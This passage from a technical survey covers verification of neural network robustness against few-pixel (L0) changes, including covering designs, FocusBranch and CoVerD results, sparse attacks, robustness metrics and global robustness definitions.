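NNV and n2v, two VNN-COMP entries from Vanderbilt University, offer optional probabilistic guarantees for networks too large for their exact methods. Both use conformal prediction, which estimates from samples a range that will contain a new random output with a chosen probability. SobolBox, another entry, spreads its test points evenly through the neighbourhood and then searches around those with the most extreme outputs. It reports a claim as proved if all the outputs it has computed stay within the required limits. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because the true range of outputs can extend beyond the computed ones.

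SobolBox reported 115 of the ACAS Xu properties as proved, and the organisers penalised none of these answers. On a set of image-generating networks, they penalised two of its 21 answers. SobolBox found ten counterexamples there, while the leading programs found 12. A result of this kind belongs under "unknown" in the log of a d-robustness check, along with the sampling method, number of samples and confidence level.

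## Checking d-robustness at one input under L0

A verifier for L-infinity works on a single cube around x. The L0 neighbourhood is a non-convex union of boxes, one for each choice of d pixels, and only the chosen pixels can vary within each box. A verifier has to cover every box to prove d-robustness. For a 784-pixel greyscale image, the number of boxes rises from 784 when d = 1 to 80,007,984 when d = 3. These boxes already include changes to fewer than d pixels.

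For stored images and d = 1, a developer may not need a verifier. A greyscale pixel can take 255 other values, so only 784 × 255 = 199,920 stored images differ from a 784-pixel image x in exactly one pixel. A computer can run a small network on all of them, which settles the claim for stored images. About 20 billion images differ from x in exactly two pixels. Colour images have many more neighbours because each pixel has about 16.8 million possible colours. Even for d = 1, a 32 by 32 colour image has about 17 billion neighbours.

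### One query for each choice of pixels

An L-infinity verifier can usually handle one of these boxes without modification, because it takes a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate. The developer sets these to 0 and 1 for the chosen pixels, and sets both to the pixel's value in x for the rest. The network is d-robust at x if the verifier proves that no box contains an adversarial example, and finding one in any box disproves d-robustness.

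The small network from the previous section, with the score $0.3 - |x_1 - x_2|$, has two boxes at (0.5, 0.5) when d = 1. In one of them $x_2$ stays at 0.5 and $x_1$ is free. At $x_1 = 0$ the score is −0.2, so the label switches and the network is not 1-robust under L0.

If a verifier took a hundredth of a second per box, checking a 784-pixel image would take 51 minutes for d = 2, about nine days for d = 3 and over 770 years for d = 5. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call the box-by-box approach infeasible for more than two pixels.

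### Covering designs

A verifier can avoid most of this work by freeing more than d pixels at once. If it proves in one query that the label is constant when 50 particular pixels are free, it has also proved this for all 2,118,760 choices of five pixels among those 50.

The sets of free pixels, called blocks, must together include every choice of d pixels. A collection with this property is a covering design. For example, an image with seven pixels has 21 pairs, and these seven blocks of three contain all of them:

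{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Seven queries, instead of 21, can therefore prove 2-robustness. For a 784-pixel image and d = 5, a covering design needs at least 1.15 million blocks of 50 pixels or at least 962 blocks of 200. Actual designs need more than these minimums because their blocks overlap.

Large blocks are harder to verify. A block of 50 pixels contains images in which all 50 have changed, and 50 white pixels may be enough to draw a different digit. If the verifier fails on a block, the network may still be d-robust, so the program has to split the block into smaller ones and try again.

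Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented a verifier of this kind, Calzone, at the programming-languages conference SPLASH (2023). Calzone replaces each failed block with a covering design of smaller blocks. To choose the block sizes, it first tests random blocks of many sizes, records how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes, and calculates which sequence of sizes should finish soonest. If a block with only d pixels still fails, Calzone passes it to an exact solver, so it is a complete verifier given enough time. Its successor CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), can start from a design with blocks of different sizes.

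### Bounds that count the changed pixels

Calzone and CoVerD let every pixel in a block change at once, although the robustness claim being checked allows only d changes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed much of this over-approximation by calculating bounds directly over the L0 neighbourhood. Earlier researchers had calculated such bounds for greyscale images, and the new method also covers colour images.

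For a linear function, the calculation is the one that gave the L0 radii of classifiers A and B. Each pixel has a largest possible contribution to a fall in the function, and the lowest value over the neighbourhood comes from adding up the d most damaging contributions. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give an example with inputs between −1 and 1, x = (−0.3, 0, 0.65) and d = 2. One neuron computes

$$2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$$

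which is 3.95 at x. The three inputs can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three change, the bound is −12. If only two can change, the bound is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. The difference looks small, but it affects the later layers. With the looser bounds, the network's output lies between −1 and 32, and with the tighter ones it lies between 0.05 and 31.15, which proves that the output is never negative.

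The neighbourhood's non-convex shape causes no difficulty in this calculation, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains it). Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also found the exact shape of the hull. Each coordinate of an input has moved some fraction of the way to its limit. For example, a pixel lowered from 0.8 to 0.4 has moved one half of the way to 0. The hull consists of all allowed inputs whose fractions add up to at most d.

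A simpler shape keeps the condition on the shares but lets coordinates go beyond their limits. In high dimensions its volume is almost the same as the hull's, but its bounds are much worse because the whole budget can go to the most damaging coordinate. In the example, the bound becomes 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15.

Precise bounds on linear functions are still not enough for most networks. Different neurons reach their lowest values when different pixels change, but the ReLU relaxation uses all of these values together. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the bounds without any splitting, for d = 1 and the first 100 test images. On one fully connected MNIST network, the bounds proved the claim at 94 of the 97 images where it was true. They proved it at none of the 94 such images on the largest convolutional MNIST network, and at none of the 61 on a CIFAR-10 network. The counts of true claims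 come from Calzone. Inside CoVerD, where each query involves at most 200 pixels, the same bounds shortened the total time on the hardest problems by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07.

### Proofs for three to six pixels

The newest of these programs, FocusBranch, can also split a claim by naming one changed pixel at a time. For d = 5 it can begin with the entire neighbourhood. If the bound is too loose, it divides the neighbourhood into 784 overlapping parts, in each of which one named pixel and up to four others can change. A proof for one part covers about 15.5 billion of the 2.4 trillion boxes. FocusBranch splits any part it cannot prove by naming another pixel. It can also require at least a certain number of the changed pixels to come from a larger set, and divide that set with a covering design. It chooses where to begin after testing a sample of parts.

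Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with CoVerD, using the improved bounds in both. They excluded images with a known adversarial example within d pixels, then gave each program 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. The table adds up their results for 11 networks, plus two more at d = 3.

| d (pixels) | Claims left after the attacks | FocusBranch proved | CoVerD with improved bounds proved |
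|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 (99.8%) | 950 (99.6%) |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 782 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 375 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 131 (20.3%) |

Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from engineering, because it can process many parts in one batch and the other program cannot. The time limit was also much shorter than the five hours per image allowed in the earlier CoVerD experiments.

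The totals combine networks with very different results. With six pixels, FocusBranch proved 88.7% of the remaining claims for one convolutional MNIST network but only 8.5% for a network trained on pictures of clothing. Evidence for colour images is limited. Deng and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 images with d = 3 and proved four of the five remaining claims. Three colour pixels contain nine coordinates, so each box has nine free dimensions.

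One fully connected MNIST network labelled all 100 test images correctly. Attacks disproved 6-robustness at 54 of them. FocusBranch then proved it at 29 of the other 46, leaving 17 claims unproved.

### Lower and upper bounds from a grid

Ruan and colleagues take a different approach and estimate the L0 radius from both sides. Their method runs the network on a grid of inputs in each box, and it can stop at any time with a lower and an upper bound. It starts with t = 1, where t is the number of free coordinates, and proceeds as follows:

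1. For every choice of t coordinates, run the network on a grid of values for these coordinates. The program puts all the grid points into one large array (a tensor) so that a graphics processor can handle them in parallel.
2. For each choice, record the largest fall in the confidence of x's label and the input that causes it. Sort the choices by the size of this fall.
3. Check the label at the input with the largest fall. If it is still x's label, record t changes as safe. If it is different, t changes are enough to switch the label, and the search is over.
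4. For the upper bound, apply the recorded changes one after another, most damaging first, until the label switches. Then undo any changes that turn out to be unnecessary, and count the rest.
5. If the bounds do not yet meet, increase t by one and repeat.

At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), classifier B needs only one round. Moving any one coordinate to 0 lowers B's score from 1.5 to 0.5, so one change does not switch the label. Two such changes lower the score to −0.5 and switch it. B is therefore 1-robust but not 2-robust at this input.

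Step 3 can go wrong when there are more than two labels. Suppose x has the first label, and the confidences are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at one grid point and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 at another. Confidence in the first label falls most at the first point, where the label is unchanged, but the label switches at the second point. A safer version would compare the labels at all grid points, which takes almost no extra computation because the network has already run on them.

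The method also has to account for inputs between the grid points. Ruan and colleagues assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a constant K limits how fast its outputs can change. If the margin changes by at most 10 per unit in any one pixel and the grid points are 0.01 apart, the margin between two grid points can be up to 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 lower than at the nearer grid point. A proof for t = 1 therefore requires a known value of K and a margin above 0.05 at every grid point.

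This argument works only with an ordinary distance inside each box, such as L-infinity. Under L0, moving a pixel by half a grid step still counts as a full change, so a finer grid would not reduce the possible error. Wu and colleagues exclude L0 from the Lipschitz guarantees of their game-based method.

Ruan and colleagues prove that finding the exact radius is NP-hard. The number of network runs rises steeply with t. With ten values per coordinate, a 784-pixel image needs 7,840 runs for t = 1, about 31 million for t = 2 and 80 billion for t = 3.

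The first rounds were often sufficient. On a network for images of digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, the first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image. For an image chosen as a difficult case, the first upper bound was 27 pixels, and the second round reduced the gap between the bounds from 26 pixels to 1. The average estimate over 5,300 images was 1.97 after the first round and 2.1 at the end. These values are credible as upper bounds because each comes with an adversarial example that anyone can check. The lower bounds depend on the grid and on step 3.

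### Sparse attacks

The upper-bound half of this method is an attack, and Ruan and colleagues compared it with other attacks on 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, it found adversarial examples that changed 2.62 pixels on average, fewer than any other attack tested. On MNIST, it matched the best of them and was 18 times faster than the saliency-based attack JSMA.

JSMA calculates how strongly each pixel affects each score, changes the one or two most influential pixels, and repeats this until the label changes. Other attacks use optimisation to try to change as few pixels as possible. The simpler one-pixel attacks generate candidate images and submit them to the network until one succeeds, so they need no access to the weights. They can require a very large number of queries, which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) reduced in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* by automatically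 constructing programs that carry out the search.

The testing tool DeepConcolic uses the optimisation method of Ruan and colleagues to search for the input closest to an existing test, under L0, that activates a neuron no test has activated before. Some of the resulting inputs are also adversarial examples. However, a set of tests that activates nearly every neuron can still miss adversarial examples, so high neuron coverage doesn't establish d-robustness.

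Different L0 attacks can give very different results on the same network. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-100 network labelled 67.0% of the unaltered images correctly. With an L0 limit of 10, it labelled 60.9% correctly under SAIF, an attack that uses gradients, and 41.6% under Sparse-RS, a random search that only queries the network. An evaluation with SAIF alone would have missed adversarial examples for at least 19% of the images.

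The choice of attack also affects comparisons between networks. In the same experiments, a second network scored almost the same as the first under SAIF (60.4%) but did nearly 13 points better than the first under Sparse-RS (54.3%). Gradients show the effect of a small change, but an L0 attacker can move a pixel across its whole range, so an attack that tries large jumps can do better with less information. A developer should run at least one attack of each kind before spending hours on a proof.

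### The number of labels and the number of changes

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir and co-authors argue that a network with m labels should have adversarial examples at an L0 distance of roughly m, however many coordinates the input has, and that the attacker can choose the new label.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier. To give some label c the highest score, an attacker has to make it beat m − 1 rivals, which means raising up to m − 1 margins above zero. Suppose the attacker changes m − 1 coordinates by the amounts in a vector δ. The margins then change by Mδ, where M is a square table of weights with one row per margin and one column per changed coordinate. If M is invertible, the equations

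$$M\delta = b$$

have a solution for every list b of desired changes. With ten labels, nine coordinates are enough, whether the image has 784 coordinates or 150,528. A ReLU network is linear only in pieces, so Shamir and co-authors extend the argument by following the changing input from one piece to the next.

But the equations do not keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Classifier B has two labels, so changing one coordinate should be enough, but that coordinate would have to fall below zero. Within the limits, two coordinates must change. The difference can be much greater. For example, the 784-pixel classifier gives label 1 if the average pixel value is at least 0.4. If every pixel in an image is 0.5, an attacker has to remove more than 78.4 in total to change the label and can lower each pixel by at most 0.5. This takes 157 pixels, even though there are only two labels.

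The argument also holds only if M is invertible in the pieces that the input passes through. It is therefore best understood as an explanation of why adversarial examples with few changed pixels are common, and a developer cannot use it to disprove a claim at a particular image. This is consistent with the results for digits, where FocusBranch proved 6-robustness at many images for networks with ten labels, and attacks found adversarial examples that change at most six pixels at many others.

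### Classifiers that come with a certificate

The verifiers above analyse a network as it is. A developer who can change the classifier has easier options. According to Deng and colleagues, most existing L0 verification methods change how the classifier makes its prediction by hiding part of the image. These methods provide strong certificates, but each prediction takes much more computation.

In one version, the classifier keeps k random pixels of the image, hides the rest, and asks a network for a label. It repeats this with many different selections, and the most frequent label wins. An attacker who changes d pixels affects only the votes from selections that include at least one of them. For an image with n pixels, the share of such selections is

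$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Each label's share of the vote can therefore rise or fall by at most Δ. If the winner leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ, no change to d pixels can switch the result.

For 784 pixels, with 45 visible at a time and d = 5, Δ is about 0.256, so the winning class needs a lead of more than about 51 percentage points. Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate covers at most 11 changed pixels. Showing fewer pixels raises this limit but gives the network less information for classifying the image. There are too many selections to try them all, so in practice the classifier estimates the vote shares from a sample, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence. The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the underlying network.

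Box-NN, which Pal, Vidal and Sulam proposed in 2024, avoids voting. It represents each class by a set of boxes in the input space and gives an image the label of the nearest box under L0. The distance to a box is the number of coordinates that lie outside its limits, and changing one coordinate alters this number by at most 1. Suppose an image is at distance a from the nearest box of its predicted class and at distance b from the nearest box of any other class. After d changes, the first distance is at most a + d and the second is at least b − d. The label therefore stays the same if

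$$d < \frac{b-a}{2}$$

With a = 4 and b = 15, the classifier is 5-robust at the image, and a few subtractions are enough to prove it.

This works well only if the boxes of different classes are far apart in many coordinates. If every image lies in a box of its own class, the boxes have to differ in more than 2d coordinates, which is also the separation condition for robust images with different labels. Handwritten digits may come close to this, because many pixels are almost always black in some classes. In varied photographs, nearly every pixel can take nearly any value in every class, so the limits of the boxes are close to 0 and 1, and few coordinates can separate the boxes.

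### Replaced words in text

For a text classifier, d is the number of words (or tokens, the word fragments that many language models use) that an attacker can replace. If each word has a short list of permitted replacements, the neighbourhood is finite and sometimes small enough to check completely. A sentence of 20 words with eight possible replacements for each has 12,321 versions with at most two replacements, including the original, and about 508 million with exactly five.

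Longer texts and larger values of d require bounds. A verifier can enclose the numerical representations of a word and its replacements in a box and use the same calculation as for pixels. The box also contains points that represent no word, so the proof can fail even when every permitted sentence gets the same label. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen list earlier methods that used interval bounds or dynamic programming for word replacement.

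The L0 distance suits word replacements but not insertions. Adding a word at the start of a sentence shifts every later word by one position, so most positions then hold a different word. A proof that a network is robust to two replaced words therefore doesn't guarantee that it is robust to one added word.

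## From checked inputs to a claim about the classifier

A developer who checks many inputs one at a time gets a list of inputs, each marked "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". Developers usually then reduce the list to one number for the whole classifier. Each of the common numbers leaves out some information, and none can support a claim about unchecked inputs without a further assumption.

### Robust accuracy, frequency, severity and radius

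Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and at which it is d-robust. This is the figure that most papers report. Bastani and colleagues proposed two others, both calculated from the robustness radius ρ(x). The adversarial frequency is the probability that a random input has a radius of at most d, and the adversarial severity is the average radius of the inputs that fail in this way:

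$$\phi(d) = \Pr[\rho(x) \le d] \qquad\qquad \mu(d) = \mathbb{E}[\rho(x) \mid \rho(x) \le d]$$

On a test set, the frequency φ is the share of inputs with a radius of at most d, and the severity μ is the mean of those inputs' radii. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. A small μ means high severity, because the adversarial examples lie very close to the original inputs.

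Frequency does not depend on the true labels. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a frequency of 0 for every d, but its robust accuracy is 10% if there are ten equally common classes. If a classifier labels every test input correctly, its robust accuracy is 100% minus the frequency, apart from inputs whose radius is exactly d.

The table compares two invented networks that label the same five test images correctly.

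| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Radii at the five images | 0.028, 0.029, 0.032, 0.033, 0.034 | 0.001, 0.002, 0.05, 0.06, 0.1 |
| Robust accuracy at d = 0.03 | 60% | 60% |
| Frequency at d = 0.03 | 40% | 40% |
| Severity at d = 0.03 | 0.0285 | 0.0015 |
| Mean radius | 0.0312 | 0.0426 |
| Robust accuracy at d = 0.025 | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at d = 0.04 | 0% | 60% |

The two networks are tied on robust accuracy at d = 0.03, although a slightly different d would put either of them far ahead. P does better on severity, but Q does better on mean radius, even though changing two of the images by about half a grey level is enough to switch the labels Q gives them.

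Severity can also get worse when a network improves. Suppose retraining raised Q's second radius from 0.002 to 0.05 and changed nothing else. The frequency would fall from 40% to 20%, but μ would also fall, from 0.0015 to 0.001, because only the worst failure would remain. Severity is therefore meaningful only when read together with the frequency.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues recommend reporting all the radii because robust accuracy requires choosing d in advance, does not show how much change each input tolerates, and can hide differences between two networks with similar scores. They estimated the radii with a complete verifier and a variant of binary search that tests several values of d in parallel. When one query returns an answer, the program can stop any others that are no longer needed.

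They applied this to 12 widely used MNIST networks, using only images the networks labelled correctly. In a statistical test, the radii for 11 of the networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail of large radii, which raises the mean above the median. For example, if the median radius is 0.02 and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean radius is about 0.0275, but the network is 0.0275-robust at only 34% of the inputs.

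A fitted curve is a weak basis for estimating the radii of inputs that nobody has checked. The test only failed to find a significant departure from the curve, and most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples did not follow it. The radii for training and test images did not differ significantly, which is a more useful result. Images with a large radius for one network also tended to have a large radius for others, though there were exceptions.

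The main disadvantage is the amount of computation, since each radius takes several proofs. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took too much computation to give reliable distributions for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. A distribution also doesn't show which inputs have the small radii. A developer needs to know if most of them show pedestrians, so it is worth splitting any of these summaries by class.

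### From a sample to future inputs

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 test inputs at random and checks each one at the same d. For 620 of them, the classifier's label is correct and the verifier proves d-robustness. For another 300, the label is wrong or there is a known adversarial example. The verifier runs out of time on the last 80, for instance because it has to split too many ReLUs.

The robust accuracy on the sample is between 62% and 70%. It is 62% if the classifier is not d-robust at any of the 80 inputs, and 70% if it labels all 80 correctly and is d-robust at all of them.

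The value for all inputs of the same kind is less certain, because another 1,000 inputs would give slightly different counts. For a share p in a sample of n inputs, the usual 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is 3.0 percentage points on either side of 62%, and 2.8 on either side of 70%. The population's robust accuracy is therefore between about 59% and 73%.

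More computing time narrows the gap between 62% and 70%, and checking more inputs reduces the sampling error. With 10,000 inputs and the same shares, the range would be about 61% to 71%, and most of its width would come from the time-outs.

Readers need to know the denominator because the same data can produce higher percentages. Leaving out the time-outs gives 620/920, or 67%, which assumes that the hardest claims would turn out like the rest. Bosman and colleagues mention that some authors leave out inputs with a wrong label. If 100 of the 300 failures were such inputs, dividing by the other 900 inputs would give 69%.

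All of these ranges assume that the inputs are independent draws from the distribution that future inputs will follow. A thousand consecutive frames of one video are not independent and contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs. The distribution can also change after deployment. Suppose a classifier's robust accuracy is 70% for photographs taken by day and 30% for those taken at night. If 80% of the test photographs were taken by day, the overall robust accuracy is 62%. A user who takes half their photographs at night would get 50%, although the network and every proof are the same.

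A sample also shows only how often the classifier is likely to fail, not which future inputs it will fail at. Even if it passed at all 1,000 inputs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Benchmark figures

For CIFAR-10 at d = 8/255 under L-infinity, robust accuracy measured with attacks is much higher than robust accuracy backed by proofs. In 2024, Bartoldson and co-authors reported about 74% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, for a network with 366 million parameters. The best proved figures from a few years earlier were about 40%, which Zhang and co-authors reached in 2021 with networks whose units calculate L-infinity distances instead of weighted sums. Later work may have improved on both figures.

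The 74% is an upper bound and the 40% is a lower bound, but they belong to different networks, so neither network's true value has to lie between them. Nobody can currently run a complete verifier on the larger network, and developers of certifiable networks accept lower accuracy on ordinary images to make proofs possible.

The two measures can also differ widely for the same network. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, tested at a Euclidean distance of 36/255. The network labelled 85.7% of the unaltered test images correctly and 31.9% under a PGD attack, but 0% had a proof of robustness. These results show only that its robust accuracy is between 0% and 31.9%.

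L0 has no equally well-established benchmark. The closest figure from an attack is the 54.3% that the better CIFAR-100 network in the previous section reached under Sparse-RS. The FocusBranch proofs at d = 6 put the robust accuracy of one MNIST network between 29% and 46% on 100 test images. If those images are a random sample, the range for all MNIST images is about 20% to 56%.

### Variation between training runs

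Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. The training program generates these choices from a number called a seed, so changing the seed gives a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the share of proved claims depends on the seed.

The experiment used ten networks with the same four-layer architecture but different seeds. Each was trained on MNIST until its test accuracy reached 99.4%. α,β-CROWN was then run on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per claim. The experiment was repeated with pictures of the surface of Mars, where the task is to detect frost and the accuracy threshold was 84%. The table shows some of the results under L-infinity.

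| Images | d | Mean share proved | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The best and worst seeds differed by as much as 83 points. Le and Cao contrast the 28.9 with the standard deviation of the MNIST networks' accuracy, which was only 0.057 points. Accuracy varied so little partly because they stopped every run at the same accuracy.

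The values of d also make the differences look larger, because in this range the proved share falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in d. A standard deviation of 28.9 points could therefore come from differences of only about 0.001 in the typical radius, or a quarter of a grey level. Two networks with nearly the same radii can get very different scores if d lies between those radii, as with P and Q. This is a good reason to report several values of d.

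Le and Cao compared these standard deviations with the largest improvement in certified robustness from each of 11 earlier papers. These improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are likely to be unconvincing. But they trained their own networks in the ordinary way. Researchers who aim for certified robustness normally train networks to make proofs easier, and those networks may vary much less between seeds. For the Mars images, the statistical test also used the largest of six standard deviations, and even this was not significantly above 9.85 points. The experiment shows that researchers should train several networks before claiming a small improvement, but it does not show that the 11 improvements were due to chance.

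Seed variance doesn't affect the proofs for a finished network, since they apply to that network and its weights. It matters if a developer retrains the network, because the new one needs a new check, or trains ten networks and keeps the one with the best score. Le and Cao tested whether such a choice carries over to other images by splitting the 100 images into two halves. For MNIST, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.966, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars images, the correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. The lower correlations are probably partly due to sampling error, since each half had only 50 images. A simple precaution is to choose the network on one set of inputs and measure its robust accuracy on another.

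### Limiting how fast the scores change

A larger sample gives a more precise rate but proves nothing about any particular unchecked input. Several groups have therefore looked for a property of the whole classifier, called global robustness. Only a constant classifier satisfies the obvious definition, d-robustness at every input, so each alternative has to allow the label to change somewhere.

Katz and colleagues put the condition on the scores. A network is (δ, ε)-globally robust in a region D if, for any two inputs in D within distance δ of each other, the score of every label differs by less than ε:

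$$\text{distance}(x_1,x_2)\le\delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f_j(x_1)-f_j(x_2)|<\varepsilon \quad \text{for every label } j$$

If the winning score at an input in D leads by at least 2ε, every input in D within distance δ of it has the same label. One proof therefore covers infinitely many inputs. The label can still change where two scores are almost equal, so the network does not have to be constant.

Classifier B from the earlier sections has four weights, all equal to 2, so a change of 0.1 in every coordinate moves its score by at most 0.8. B therefore has this property over the whole input space for δ = 0.1 and any ε above 0.8.

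The step-by-step argument that rules out d-robustness everywhere also limits how small ε can be. Take two images at L-infinity distance 0.2, and suppose the probability of some label is nearly 1 at the first and nearly 0 at the second. With δ = 8/255, seven steps along the straight line connect them. If the line lies inside D, the probability must change by at least about 1/7 in some step, so ε must be at least about 0.14. The label guarantee then applies only where the lead is about 0.29 or more.

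Proving the global property is much harder than proving d-robustness at one input, because neither of the two inputs being compared is fixed. Katz and colleagues encoded two copies of the network in one query, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The query also covers a larger region, so more of these ReLUs can be either on or off. In 2017, Reluplex could handle several hundred units for the local property but only a few dozen for the global one.

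Katz and colleagues suggest dividing D into smaller regions and checking them on separate machines. The regions would have to overlap by δ because otherwise no query would include two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a border.

### Refusing to answer near the boundary

Leino and colleagues let the classifier return ⊥, a special answer meaning that it gives no label. Their definition requires that no two inputs within distance d of each other get different ordinary labels. A strip at least d wide, where the answer is ⊥, then separates any two classes, so the classifier can use many labels. A classifier that always returns ⊥ also satisfies the definition, so the property is useless without a measure of how often the classifier gives an ordinary label.

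They build such a classifier from an ordinary network. For each label i, let $K_i$ be a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the score $f_i$ can change per unit of distance anywhere in the input space. If j is the label of x, the added score for ⊥ is

$$f_\perp(x) = \max_{i\ne j}\{\, f_i(x) + (K_i+K_j)\,d \,\}$$

The check assumes the worst case, in which every rival's score rises as fast as possible while the winner's falls as fast as possible. If the winning score is still higher, no input within distance d can have another label. Every ordinary answer is therefore a proof that the underlying network is d-robust at that input. Any two inputs with different ordinary answers are also more than 2d apart, so building the network with d/2 is enough for the global property at distance d.

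For B with d = 0.1, one label's score is s(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 8, and the other label's score is always 0. The classifier gives a label only if s(x) is above 0.8 or below −0.8. It gives a label at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where s(x) is 1.5, but not at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), where s(x) is 0.7. It gives no label on about 26% of the input space.

B is linear, so the limit is exact. In deeper networks, Leino and colleagues multiply limits for the separate layers, and the product can be much too large. For example, the score of the small network, $0.3 - |x_1 - x_2|$, changes by at most 2 per unit of L-infinity distance, but each of the network's two layers has a limit of 2, so the product is 4. At (0.5, 0.5), the method proves robustness only for d below 0.075, while the true radius is 0.15. With d = 0.1, it would refuse to label this input even though the network is d-robust there.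 *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) acknowledges that loose limits can make these classifiers reject more points than necessary. It also relaxes the requirement so that a set of the highest-scoring labels has to stay the same, but the order within the set may change.

Leino and colleagues reduce the looseness through training. They treat ⊥ as a wrong answer for every training image, which penalises a network whose scores change too fast. For CIFAR-10, the calculated global limit was over ten million for an ordinary network and 15.8 for theirs. They also prove that if local limits are enough to verify robustness at a finite set of inputs, another classifier exists that gives those inputs the same labels and needs only a single global limit to verify them, though training may not find it.

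The resulting CIFAR-10 network labelled 77.0% of the unaltered images correctly without ⊥. With ⊥, it gave a correct label, and hence a proof, for 58.4%, and refused to label another 18.6% for which the underlying label was right. Checking all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds and 42 minutes for two earlier methods, because the limits do not depend on the input and only have to be calculated once.

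These figures are for a Euclidean distance of 36/255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance allows a change of only about 0.65 grey levels in each. The 58.4% is therefore not comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255 under L-infinity. Leino and colleagues note that the definitions also work for L-infinity, but that their method of calculating the limits is loose in that case.

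### Requiring robustness only for confident predictions

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, keep the original classifier and exclude inputs where its margin m(x) over the closest rival label is small. For a given class and kind of change, the classifier is globally robust above a threshold τ if every input x of that class satisfies

$$m(x)\ge\tau \;\Rightarrow\; N(x')=N(x) \text{ for every permitted change } x' \text{ of } x$$

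A positive threshold τ excludes inputs close to the decision boundary, whose margins are near zero, so the classifier can still have several labels. The aim is to find the smallest τ for which the statement is true. For B's label 1 and L-infinity changes of up to 0.1, the smallest τ is 0.8. An input with a score of 0.78, such as (0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41), switches label when every coordinate falls by 0.1.

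Once someone has proved a threshold, checking a new input takes one run of the network. Confidence alone still does not determine the radius. Multiplying B's scores by 10 raises its confidence everywhere, but it also raises the threshold from 0.8 to 8. A threshold is useful only if we also know what share of realistic inputs, such as photographs, exceed it, because the guarantee covers only those inputs.

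The condition applies to every possible image, including random noise, so a single meaningless image with a large margin and a nearby adversarial example can raise the threshold for all the meaningful ones. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because there is generally no formal description of which images are meaningful.

The program VHAGaR expresses the search as an optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables. It can stop at any time with two bounds on the confidence margin. The classifier is globally robust at margins above the upper bound and not at margins below the lower bound, while the answer for margins between them is unknown. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an existing global verifier. Sampling inputs from a dataset gave lower bounds that were 9.2 times smaller, so sampling alone missed many inputs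 that the classifier labels confidently but not robustly.

The program handles L-infinity changes and six other kinds, such as rotation and a change of brightness. In one experiment, it found the exact threshold above which blackening a 3-by-3 square at the centre of a digit cannot turn a 2 into a 3. This result covers a single change to nine particular pixels, so it is much weaker than a nine-pixel claim under L0, which would cover every choice of nine pixels and every value for them.

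### Allowing rare failures

Checking every possible input limits these methods to small networks. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, relax the claim. They require only that inputs with a confidence of at least κ rarely have a radius below ρ:

$$\Pr[\,\text{radius}(x)<\rho \;\mid\; \text{confidence}(x)\ge\kappa\,]<\eta$$

Confidence is usually low near the boundary, and any confident inputs that still fail can have a small total probability, so the classifier does not have to be constant.

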